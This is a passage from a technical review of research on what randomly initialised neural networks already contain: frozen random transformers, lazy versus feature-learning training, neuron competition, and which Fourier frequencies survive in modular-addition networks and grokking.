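| Modular addition | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| Retrieval | 17.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100.0 | 48.5 |
| Bracket balancing | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training only the unembedding comes closest to testing whether the functions are latent in the intact network, because it reads the random network's final state without changing anything before it. On modular addition, this did no better than guessing on new sums, although it fitted 47.9% of the training sums. In the retrieval task, picking one of the listed values at random would score about 13%. Even the 92.3% on brackets is unimpressive, since a transformer whose attention only adds up everything so far reached 97.3%. These algorithms therefore aren't available to a simple readout until training has also changed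 the input embeddings.

For three of the tasks, training the input embeddings was enough, and the unembedding could stay random. Position embeddings mattered most in decimal addition, probably because the network has to line up matching digits. Bracket balancing did not need them, so the network could solve it with 8,192 trained parameters, about as many as the whole width-16 transformer has.

The embeddings work like a lookup table, giving each token the same vector whatever the other tokens are. In modular addition, they can place each number on a circle, but only the frozen layers can combine two numbers into a sum.

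How little the frozen layers have to contain is clearer from a theorem by Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*. They proved that a wide enough random transformer can, with probability 1, exactly simulate every transformer in a given class if someone chooses the right embedding. For a single attention head, the proof is short. Let *W*_Q and *W*_K be the target's query and key matrices, and let *W* be the matrix that determines what it copies. Let *R*_Q, *R*_K and *R* be the corresponding random matrices, with the fixed unembedding included in *R*. The random head reproduces the target if the embedding *E* satisfies

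*E R*_Q = *W*_Q, *E R*_K = *W*_K and *E R* = *W*.

These equations are linear in *E*, and with random matrices they almost always have a solution if *E* has enough columns. Solving them in effect writes the target's weights into the embedding. Liu and colleagues compare this to a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can run any program given as input.

The required width grows roughly as the number of heads raised to the power of the number of layers. A random transformer of width 1,024 can simulate every target that has two layers, four heads per layer, 24 dimensions per head and a four-token vocabulary. The theorem covers attention layers and some kinds of feed-forward layer, but not the standard layer normalization in Zhong and Andreas's networks, so it doesn't strictly explain their results.

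Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the right embedding. On retrieval tasks that chain up to four lookups, attention-only random transformers scored between 29% and 35%, compared with 20% for guessing. A fully trained one reached 99.5% on the three-step version. With layer normalization and residual connections, the random transformers scored between 86% and 96%. A frozen transformer that Liu and colleagues designed by hand, using only zeros and ones, reached 100% on all of these tasks, so success on them does not depend on the frozen weights being random.

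If the same frozen layers can run any small transformer, they already contain a bracket-balancing algorithm only in the sense that a computer contains every program it could run. They supply general ways to compare and combine tokens, and the embeddings determine which algorithm the layers carry out.

### Steering a random transformer with a prompt

The embeddings can stay random too if a prompt supplies the missing information. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved this in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* for a transformer with one attention head and no feed-forward layers. Their "soft" prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input, and these need not correspond to any words.

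The theorem concerns functions *f* that assign a number to each point on a smooth, bounded surface of any dimension. It requires nearby points to have similar values, with |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| at most *C*‖*x* − *y*‖^α for some constant *C* and some α between 0 and 1. It also assumes independent Gaussian weights, a hidden dimension well above the input dimension, and sample points drawn uniformly at random from the surface.

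The proof uses an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given samples *x*ᵢ with known values *y*ᵢ, it estimates *f*(*x*) as

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²).

This is an average in which samples near *x* count most, and *h* sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore solve a set of linear equations for each prompt vector, so that the random head scores it by the distance from *x* to *x*ᵢ and returns *y*ᵢ. They add a constant to these scores to outweigh the input's attention to itself. The random weights allow a solution with probability 1.

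The error shrinks as the prompt gets longer. For a smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, halving the average squared error takes about four times as many prompt vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. In tests on a sphere, the constructed prompts did practically as well as the estimator.

Each prompt vector stores one sample of the function, so everything specific to the function is in the prompt. The random head computes the weighted average. Hsu and Lai have not extended the proof to several layers or heads, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary text could steer an untrained language model in this way.

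### Interpretable features in random transformers

Random transformers can also mislead researchers who are looking for circuits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tools that Biderman and colleagues warned about, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A language model writes an explanation of each feature, and a score measures how well the explanation identifies the tokens that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to versions with random weights.

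In many settings, especially with larger models, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones. The researchers also tested a trained model that received new random numbers each time a token appeared, and its explanations scored close to chance. The method therefore needs some consistent structure in the input, but that structure can come from the text. The researchers suggest that random layers may preserve this structure, or even make the activity sparser.

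Most features in random transformers responded to only one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

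The network doesn't determine the list of features either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starts. In one case, the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them.

Intervening on the network is a stronger test than describing its features, but it can fail in a similar way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied a common version of this test, in which researchers propose an algorithm and train a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

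One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a flexible enough non-linear map, untrained Pythia models matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time even though they couldn't do the task, so the map was evidently supplying the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler non-linear maps were enough as training went on, so researchers who claim to have found a circuit should specify how complicated a map they needed.

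### Whether full training uses the same mechanisms

Zhong and Andreas leave open how their results relate to ordinary training. Full training might gradually develop the mechanisms that trained embeddings bring out of the random layers, or it might take entirely different routes. The similar attention patterns and circular embeddings fit both possibilities, because the task may favour those solutions.

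One could investigate this by fully training a wide transformer, then resetting only its internal layers to their initial values. If the model still solved the task, the initial layers would have been sufficient for use with the trained embeddings. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the embeddings and layers may have changed together while keeping much of the original mechanism.

The narrow networks show that training can go beyond what the random layers can already do. At width 16, training only the embeddings reached 1.3% on modular addition, while training every weight reached 97.2%. Full training must have made useful changes to the internal layers, unless a suitable encoding existed and gradient descent failed to find it.

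## How far training moves the weights, and which neurons win

Whether full training builds new mechanisms depends partly on how far it moves the weights. In the *lazy regime*, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialization, and its internal units respond to nearly the same things before and after training. In the *feature-learning regime*, the weights move enough to change what those units respond to. A network can reach a low training loss in either regime, so we can't identify the regime from the loss alone.

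### Training as reweighting

Let *f*(*x*; *w*) be a network's output for input *x* and weights *w*, and let *w*₀ be its starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to *w*₀,

*f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀).

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the output for *x* changes as that weight increases. Each entry varies with the input, so it is a feature of the input, and the random start fixes all of these features. Training only chooses *w* − *w*₀, which determines how much of each feature to add to the output. For example, if the output is more sensitive to some weight when the photograph shows a dog, a slight increase in that weight raises the output more for dogs than for other things, without any neuron becoming a dog detector.

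Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that fully connected networks behave this way in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. They described training with a function of two inputs,

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; *w*) · ∇*f*(*x*′; *w*),

which measures how much a small training step on *x*′ changes the output for *x*. In an ordinary network, this kernel depends on the random start and changes during training. In the infinite limit, it stays constant, and it is the same for every random start. No draw of starting weights then has better features than another, which leaves little room for lucky tickets.

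The network can still learn because small changes in many neurons' activity add up to a large change in the output. The wider the layer, the less each neuron's activity changes.

### Scale matters more than width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model, not just a wide network, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

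A model with only two weights shows how their initial size affects how far training has to move them. Let its output be *a* × *b* minus the starting value of *a* × *b*, so that it begins at 0, and suppose it has to learn to output 1. If both weights start at 10, each has to grow only to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1.005, roughly tenfold.

The linear approximation works well when the weights start at 10 and badly when they start at 0.1. From 10, it predicts that each weight must move by 0.05, which gives an output of 1.0025. From 0.1, it predicts a move of 5, which gives an output of 26.

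Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion for this. For a squared-error loss, training is lazy if

(distance to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is far below 1. Slope means the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and curvature means how fast that gradient changes. In the example, this comes to 1/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.005 when the weights start at 10 and 50 when they start at 0.1.

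Wide networks train lazily only under some scalings. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that early theorists divided the final layer's weights by the square root of the width. Dividing them by the width itself forces the weights to move further, and even infinitely wide networks then learn features. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to bending a material, where a small force leaves the internal structure unchanged and a larger force rearranges it.

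*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the size of the initial weights, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate among the other factors that can determine the regime. It notes that a network may begin in the lazy regime and leave it later. This is one explanation for grokking, where a network does well on new examples only long after it has fitted the training data.

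### Tickets in the tangent space

The online discussion that questioned what supermasks show about ordinary training also produced a proposal, in 2021, that the real tickets are points in the *tangent space* at initialization rather than subnetworks. The tangent space is the set of all functions that the linear approximation can produce.

Each training example gives an equation that the final weights must satisfy. If the weights move very little, these equations are approximately linear in the change in weights, *w* − *w*₀. A large network usually has more weights than training examples, so the equations have many solutions. The random initial weights determine which functions are available, and training selects one of them.

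This fits gradient descent better than supermasks do. A supermask sets many weights to zero at once, which gradient descent has no particular tendency to do, whereas small changes to all the weights can reach any nearby function in the tangent space.

But even if the proposal were right, circuits would be "already there" only in a weak sense. Jacot and colleagues proved, for inputs on a sphere and most kinds of neuron, that the kernel in the infinite-width limit is positive definite. So for any finite set of distinct inputs and any labels, even random ones, the tangent space contains a function that fits them. The starting weights therefore contain nothing specific to dogs. Information about dogs enters through the choice of *w* − *w*₀, much as it enters a supermask through the choice of which weights to keep.

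The proposal also relies on the empirical claim that training moves the weights of large networks so little that the linear approximation holds throughout.

### Practical networks and their linear approximations

One reply suggested finding the best function in the tangent space of a random network and checking whether it performs as well as a normally trained network. Chizat and colleagues had already run a similar test on CIFAR-10. They widened two standard image networks and trained each in the usual way, then compared this with training each with its output multiplied by ten million, which kept it in the lazy regime. The table shows accuracy in percent.

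| Network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The lazy networks did not fit their training images, so fixed features can't fully explain the gap. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to bad conditioning, which makes learning extremely slow in some directions. They also cite two other fixed-feature methods that reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same test, and a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. Learning features probably adds much less than the 28 to 34 points in the table, but ordinary training still did better than all of these methods.

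In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when during training the linear approximation becomes good enough. They trained a network normally up to some point, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the approximation. Their main experiments used ResNet-20 on two sets of small photographs, and several other image networks gave similar results.

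The kernel changed fastest at the beginning. Within three or four passes through the data, it outperformed the kernel from initialization by a factor of three. After 15% to 45% of the training time, the linear approximation did as well as full training. A tangent space can therefore contain a good solution, but in these networks training had to build the right features first. Similarly, winning tickets in larger networks worked only when rewound to an early checkpoint.

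But feature learning does not always help. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) found that networks sometimes do no better than their linear approximations, depending on the architecture, the amount of data and the task. According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), the lazy regime tends to do better in fully connected networks and the feature-learning regime in convolutional ones.

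Feature learning does help in one case, a version of XOR studied in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025). The inputs vary continuously, and the researchers left one region out of training. Feature-learning networks gave correct answers in that region, but lazy networks did not. The feature-learning networks had learned to ignore irrelevant differences between inputs, while the lazy ones still represented each input by a nearly random list of numbers that depended on the initialization.

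Language models also provide some evidence. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compares ways of adjusting a transformer's settings as it gets deeper. One of them, CompleteP, is designed to keep every layer out of the lazy regime. In a 179-layer model, CompleteP used 34.4% less compute than an established method, while another alternative used 23.7% more. This evidence is only indirect, because CompleteP may also help in other ways.

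The tangent-space proposal may describe fine-tuning better than training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximations during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it reweights features that pretraining developed, and we can learn little from this evidence about the random initialization.

### A race between neurons

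Even when training changes what neurons respond to, the random initial weights can influence which neurons develop. Pinson's analysis of networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes gives the most detailed account of this. It describes each neuron by the direction of its incoming weight vector and by its size, defined as the norm of that vector times the norm of its outgoing weight vector.

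Only the examples that activate a neuron affect its incoming weights. Early in training, these examples give it a target direction, roughly the sum of those from one class minus the sum of those from the other. If a neuron gets a stronger signal from the first class, its outgoing weights turn to support that class, and its incoming weights turn towards the matching target direction.

Far from the target, the gradient mostly rotates the incoming weights and barely lengthens them. As they get closer, the neuron starts to grow. Pinson shows that, if the initial weights are small and the angle to the target changes slowly,

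size at time *t* ≈ starting size × exp(rate × cos(angle) × *t*).

The cosine is 1 when the incoming weights point straight at the target and 0 when they are at right angles to it. With a rate of 1, a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 grows by a factor of *e*⁹, or about 8,100, by time 10, while one with a cosine of 0.6 grows by a factor of *e*⁶, or about 400. If they started at the same size, the first is then about 20 times as large as the second.

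This growth can't continue forever, because its rate depends on the remaining error. The neurons that grow first account for most of the drop in error, which slows the growth of every neuron with the same target. The others then have too little gradient to catch up.

The starting angle matters more when the initialization is small. In a simplified calculation, the same two neurons keep their starting angles, and their growth slows as the error shrinks, stopping when their sizes add up to 1. If they start at size 0.001, they end up at about 0.91 and 0.09. If they start at 0.1, they end up at about 0.65 and 0.35, because the error disappears before the better-placed neuron can get far ahead.

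Neither neuron has to be useful at initialization, so the better-placed one has a head start in the sense used earlier. Pinson argues that the same mechanism explains why signs matter so much in winning tickets, since the signs of a neuron's weights largely determine its direction. However, the analysis covers whole neurons in a single layer, while a winning ticket is usually a set of individual weights spread over several layers.

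### Predicting the winners

Pinson tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to greyscale. The network had 250 hidden neurons and had to separate aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds. There were three settings:

| Training images | Initial weights | How neurons grew |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Very small | Clearly exponential |
| 200 | Conventional size | Exponential, but less clearly |
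| 2,000 | Conventional size | Exponential growth least clear |

When the initial weights were very small, the neurons' angles at initialization largely predicted their final sizes. The angles at step 500, shortly before the loss began to fall, predicted them very well. Many neurons ended up pointing in almost the same direction. Merging these left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

With conventional initial weights, neurons lined up less closely, and Pinson could no longer merge them without affecting the loss. Early angles still predicted final size in both of these settings, but less well. Pinson shows these relationships in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say exactly how much weaker they became.

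More complex data should weaken the effect further. A harder task needs neurons in more directions, so the same 250 neurons split into more groups, with fewer competing in each. The neurons then differ less, which makes pruning harder.

Calculating a starting angle requires the training images as well as the weights, because the images determine the target. The same random network would favour different neurons on a different task, which is another reason to call the advantage a head start rather than an existing detector.

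Nobody can fully predict the outcome from step zero, even with the images. A neuron's target depends on which examples activate it, and those examples change as the neuron rotates during the first steps. The outcome depends most on how close the neuron is to its target when rapid growth begins, which depends on how the neurons have moved by then.

Measuring a little later doesn't completely solve the problem. Some groups of neurons learn more slowly because fewer examples activate them or those examples give weaker signals. Pruning by size early in training could delete a slow group that the network will need later. The targets can also change once the loss begins to fall, as the network starts to use finer details of the data. A neuron that was badly placed for the original target may be well placed for the new one and catch up.

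### Extra width as extra chances

If a network needs a well-placed neuron, a wider network is more likely to have one. The XOR networks discussed earlier showed this on a small scale. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied it in sparse parity, a harder version of the XOR problem. In sparse parity, a light has *n* switches, but only *k* of them work, and flipping any working switch always turns the light on or off. The network trains on random settings of all the switches, each paired with whether the light is on, and has to learn to predict the light from the switches.

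This is hard because someone who watches even *k* − 1 of the working switches will find no relationship between them and the light. If five of 50 switches work, there are about 2.1 million sets of five to consider.

Edelman and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent fails on some of these problems unless, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

weights × steps × examples ≥ (number of possible sets) × (desired chance of success).

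More of one resource can therefore make up for a shortage of another. A network with few training examples might still succeed if it is large enough, trains for long enough or gets lucky.

Their positive results show how width can help. They start each neuron with large weights from only a few randomly chosen switches. If these are all working switches, the neuron has fewer left to find and needs fewer examples to find them. Suppose each neuron starts with large weights from two of the 50 switches. The chance that both are among the five that work is 10 in 1,225, or about 0.8%. A network with 100 neurons has a 56% chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a network with 1,000 contains about eight on average.

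Width does not help in this way in the lazy regime. A network whose features stay fixed needs on the order of *nᵏ* examples to learn the parity accurately, however wide it is. Extra neurons only add more fixed features, which cannot adapt to the switches that determine the parity.

Edelman and colleagues also trained about 200,000 networks, with between 10 and 100,000 hidden neurons and usually between 100 and a million examples. For each combination of settings, they counted how many of 50 runs succeeded. Wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones, apart from small random variations, and could learn from datasets that were too small for narrow networks. This held with both ordinary and sparse random weights, although the proofs cover only sparse ones. In some cases, adding data lowered the success rate before raising it again.

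They then looked for winning tickets among the neurons. They trained a network of 100 neurons on the problem in which five of the 50 switches work, kept the five neurons with the largest weights, and reset those weights to their starting values. The five neurons did badly before retraining but then improved quickly, even when the training examples came in a different order. Most groups of five neurons with new random weights did not.

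Here too, the selection of neurons after training may supply part of the solution. Choosing five neurons out of 100 can convey up to 26 bits of information, and identifying the five working switches takes only about 21. If the surviving neurons are mostly the ones that started connected to working switches, then knowing which neurons survived is nearly enough to identify the switches. But pruning can only keep such neurons if the random initialization contained them, so the result also depends on a lucky start.

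Extra units do not always improve the result. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2025) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn what typical data look like. One machine, the student, learned from data generated by another, the teacher. When the student had more hidden units than it needed, only some of them came to resemble the teacher's units. If the teacher's units were unrelated to each other, the number of hidden units in the student did not affect how well it learned them.

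## Modular addition: which frequencies survive

A head start is easiest to study when researchers know what a network will learn to compute and can measure each part of that computation in the random weights. Modular addition, one of the tasks Zhong and Andreas used, allows this. The network adds two whole numbers below a modulus *p* and gives the remainder after dividing by *p*, so with a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 = 2.

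### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on sums modulo 113 and worked out how it computed them. The model's embedding places the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *t* is at an angle of *k* × *t* × 360°/113, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles.

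With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart on the circle. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. At frequency 2, the steps are twice as large, so 5 is at 154.3° and 4 is at 51.4°. Their sum, 205.7°, is again the position of 2.

The embedding stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so the network needs a trigonometric identity to add angles. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*,

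cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and a similar identity gives the sine. The attention heads and neurons compute the products. The output layer then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. The table shows these scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
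|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but with a large modulus the correct answer can score only slightly higher than a wrong one. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and answers that are off by 8 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives those same wrong answers −0.990, so when the two scores are added, they no longer come close to the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of these from its output clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it. Four other random starts led to the same algorithm, but each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

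If the modulus is prime, the task gives no reason to prefer one frequency, because renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other. Something else must determine which frequencies a network learns for a prime modulus, and the random embedding is an obvious candidate. With other moduli, the frequencies may not be interchangeable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that, modulo 66, networks that learn frequencies 22 or 33 use far fewer neurons for them.

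### Survivors among 29 circles

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on sums modulo 59 in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. Their networks had an embedding of 128 numbers per token, followed by two layers of 100 neurons. A Fourier transform splits any list of 59 numbers into a constant and waves of 29 frequencies, so the random embedding began with all 29 at roughly similar strengths. After training, usually only three to five remained as clear circles, and the rest had shrunk almost to nothing.

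To test whether a frequency's starting strength affected its survival, the researchers took ten random embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, each time with new random weights in the later layers and a new choice of training examples. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and how often it survived was 0.85. The same embedding did not always lead to the same surviving frequencies, so the other random choices mattered too.

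The researchers also raised or lowered one frequency's strength in a random embedding, reversed the transform and trained the network as usual. The frequency survived nearly 100% of the time if it started much stronger than the others, and rarely if it started much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation that a head start helps a frequency survive, because the researchers changed only that frequency's strength.

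How a frequency's strength changes early in training also helps predict whether it survives. These networks were trained with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, so all the frequencies shrank at first. Those that shrank more slowly over the first four steps were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both strength and early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting failure would be right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups.

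Some of their other results are harder to explain by starting strength. In one experiment, they gave two frequencies substantial strength and set the others near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived a near-zero frequency instead of keeping the weaker one. In another, they kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. The network struggled to solve the task with one circle and eventually developed four, so training can evidently build a circle from almost nothing.

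When only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest were kept, the network solved the task with just those two and learned faster than with all 29. With two random frequencies, it struggled and ended up with at least three circles. The strongest two were therefore better than an arbitrary pair, but they were chosen using an earlier training run, as a winning ticket's mask is.

The number of surviving frequencies rose with the size of the embedding and fell as weight decay increased. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

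The order of the training examples, as well as the starting weights, can determine which frequencies emerge. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) studied sums modulo 9,973. With the examples arranged in steps of 99, the 14 strongest frequencies at the end of training were all multiples of 101, as expected from this arrangement. With a fixed random order, the frequencies reflected the patterns in that order. Example order can't explain the differences between Nanda and colleagues' runs, which used all the training examples in every training step.

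### A race within each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain mathematically why some frequencies grow faster than others. Their network has one hidden layer and no separate embedding. Each neuron has one input weight for each number and one output weight for each possible answer. The neuron adds the input weights for the two numbers and, in the theoretical version, squares the result.

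Both lists of weights split into waves, as Ding and colleagues' embedding does. For a given frequency, let α and φ be the size and phase (sideways shift) of the wave in the input weights, and let β and ψ be the size and phase of the wave in the output weights. Squaring the sum of two input waves produces a wave in *a* + *b* with phase 2φ, so the neuron supports the correct answer most strongly when ψ = 2φ. The misalignment is *D* = 2φ − ψ.

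While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron approximately follows three equations:

dα/d*t* ≈ 2*p*αβ cos *D*

dβ/d*t* ≈ *p*α² cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* ≈ −*p*(4β + α²/β) sin *D*

The first two equations give the growth of the waves, which is fastest when *D* is zero. If *D* is more than 90°, the cosine is negative and the waves shrink at first. In the third equation, *D* moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the waves are large. Growth and better alignment therefore reinforce each other.

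A small initial advantage can become very large. Suppose two frequencies start at the same size, one perfectly aligned and the other 60° out of alignment. According to these equations, the second grows about ninefold in the time the first grows a hundredfold. If both start aligned but one is twice as large in both layers, the larger one grows a hundredfold while the other grows by about 70%. This growth is more lopsided than the exponential growth of well-placed neurons that Pinson describes, because here the growth rate itself increases with size.

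At this stage, each frequency grows independently of the others, although He et al. describe the process as competition. The fastest-growing frequency comes to dominate the neuron.

The formal theorem covers the effect of alignment. It assumes very small initial weights, neurons that square their input, training on every possible sum, and weights that change continuously rather than in steps. It also assumes that all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size with random phases. Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability, in a time roughly proportional to log *p* / (*p* × starting size). The theorem does not cover the advantage of a larger starting size, but that advantage follows from the equations and appears in the simulations.

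Neurons that square their input train unstably because a few well-aligned ones grow much faster than the rest. He et al. therefore ran their main experiments with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative. Each of these neurons also ended up with one dominant frequency.

Unlike in Ding and colleagues' networks, all 11 possible frequencies survived in these experiments, which used a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same result for a more general version of the task, with nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency. The random weights determined only which neuron took on which frequency. In Ding and colleagues' networks, all the neurons read from one shared embedding under strong weight decay, which may be why so few frequencies survived.

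In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe weight decay as a survival threshold for each neuron, which a frequency passes only by growing fast enough to overcome the decay. The neuron's starting weights determine which frequency, if any, does so first. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by a single frequency.

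### Grokking

Modular addition is also the standard example of *grokking*, the delayed jump from memorising training examples to generalising. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of all possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The circuit formed gradually, before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only its five final frequencies and how well it did without them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using those frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circuit for the training sums, while the loss on new sums stayed high. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorised solution, and accuracy on new sums jumped.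 Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, they learned to solve new sums without the delay.

He and colleagues relate grokking to the race between frequencies. They trained on 75% of the sums and distinguish three stages:

1. The network memorises the training sums. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different rates, so one begins to dominate while the others still add noise. The network also gets mirrored sums right, because it treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike, but it fails on sums it has not seen in either order.
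2. Training keeps enlarging the dominant frequency in each neuron, while weight decay removes the others. The loss on new sums falls sharply.
3. By about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay does most of the remaining work. It slowly removes the last of the noise, and accuracy on new sums approaches 100%.

The two accounts divide training differently, but in both, the frequencies that survive start to grow well before the network generalises. A jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of when a circuit began to form.

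### What training adds to the winning frequency

The random initial weights can favour a frequency, but much of the circuit is missing. The phases of a neuron's input and output waves start out unrelated, so the neuron is as likely to lower the correct answer's score as to raise it. Training aligns the phases, enlarges the dominant wave and removes most of the others.

Even a perfectly aligned neuron gives a noisy answer. Its output includes a wave that peaks at the correct sum, but also waves that depend on its own phase. He and colleagues proved that this phase-dependent noise cancels if the neurons cover all the frequencies equally, have suitably balanced phases and contribute equally. Apart from a common factor, the score for a candidate answer *c* is then

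−1 + *p*/2 if *c* = *a* + *b*, plus *p*/4 if *c* = 2*a*, plus *p*/4 if *c* = 2*b*,

with all sums taken modulo *p*. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer, 2, scores 2.5. There are two false peaks of 0.75, at 3 (twice 5) and at 1 (twice 4), and every other answer scores −1.

To test how much this balance matters, He and colleagues set the waves in 128 neurons by hand. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11. When they used all 11 but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from treating all 23 answers as equally likely.

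Some of this balance can exist before training, because random starting phases are already spread around the circle. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, training keeps the phases evenly spread while it aligns each neuron's two layers. The circuit therefore gets its variety of phases from the random initialization, and training makes that variety useful.

The starting weights do not determine how many neurons the circuit uses either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on sums modulo 31. With an ordinary training method, the circuit used the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first layer. When they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in that layer, it used about 254. Both networks had the same data and starting weights, and they learned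 the same kind of rotation algorithm. With the ordinary method, the circuit used nearly all the neurons when the network first fitted its training sums, then became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before the network generalised.

### Whether a random wave is a latent circuit

Almost every random list of numbers contains some of every frequency, so it would be misleading to call a frequency a latent circuit just because it is present in the random weights. Finding frequency 14 in a random embedding, for example, doesn't distinguish that embedding from other random ones. The same numbers could also be split into many other sets of patterns, most of them irrelevant to addition.

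Waves are special here because of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that He and colleagues' analysis presupposes that waves are relevant to modular addition, because it starts by splitting the weights into waves. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data. Increasing *a* by 1 shifts every answer *a* + *b* by one place. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts, so with small initial weights, each frequency develops almost independently. A task with a different structure can favour different patterns, and the same random weights would contain some of those too.

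Ding and colleagues make a stronger case that something is latent at initialization. They froze the random embedding, trained only the later layers, and found that the loss on unseen addition problems was sharply lower once the embedding had at least 59 dimensions, equal to the modulus. At that size, there are almost always weighted sums of the embedding's numbers that place all 59 tokens exactly on a circle. The researchers compare these circles to winning tickets that exist at initialization.

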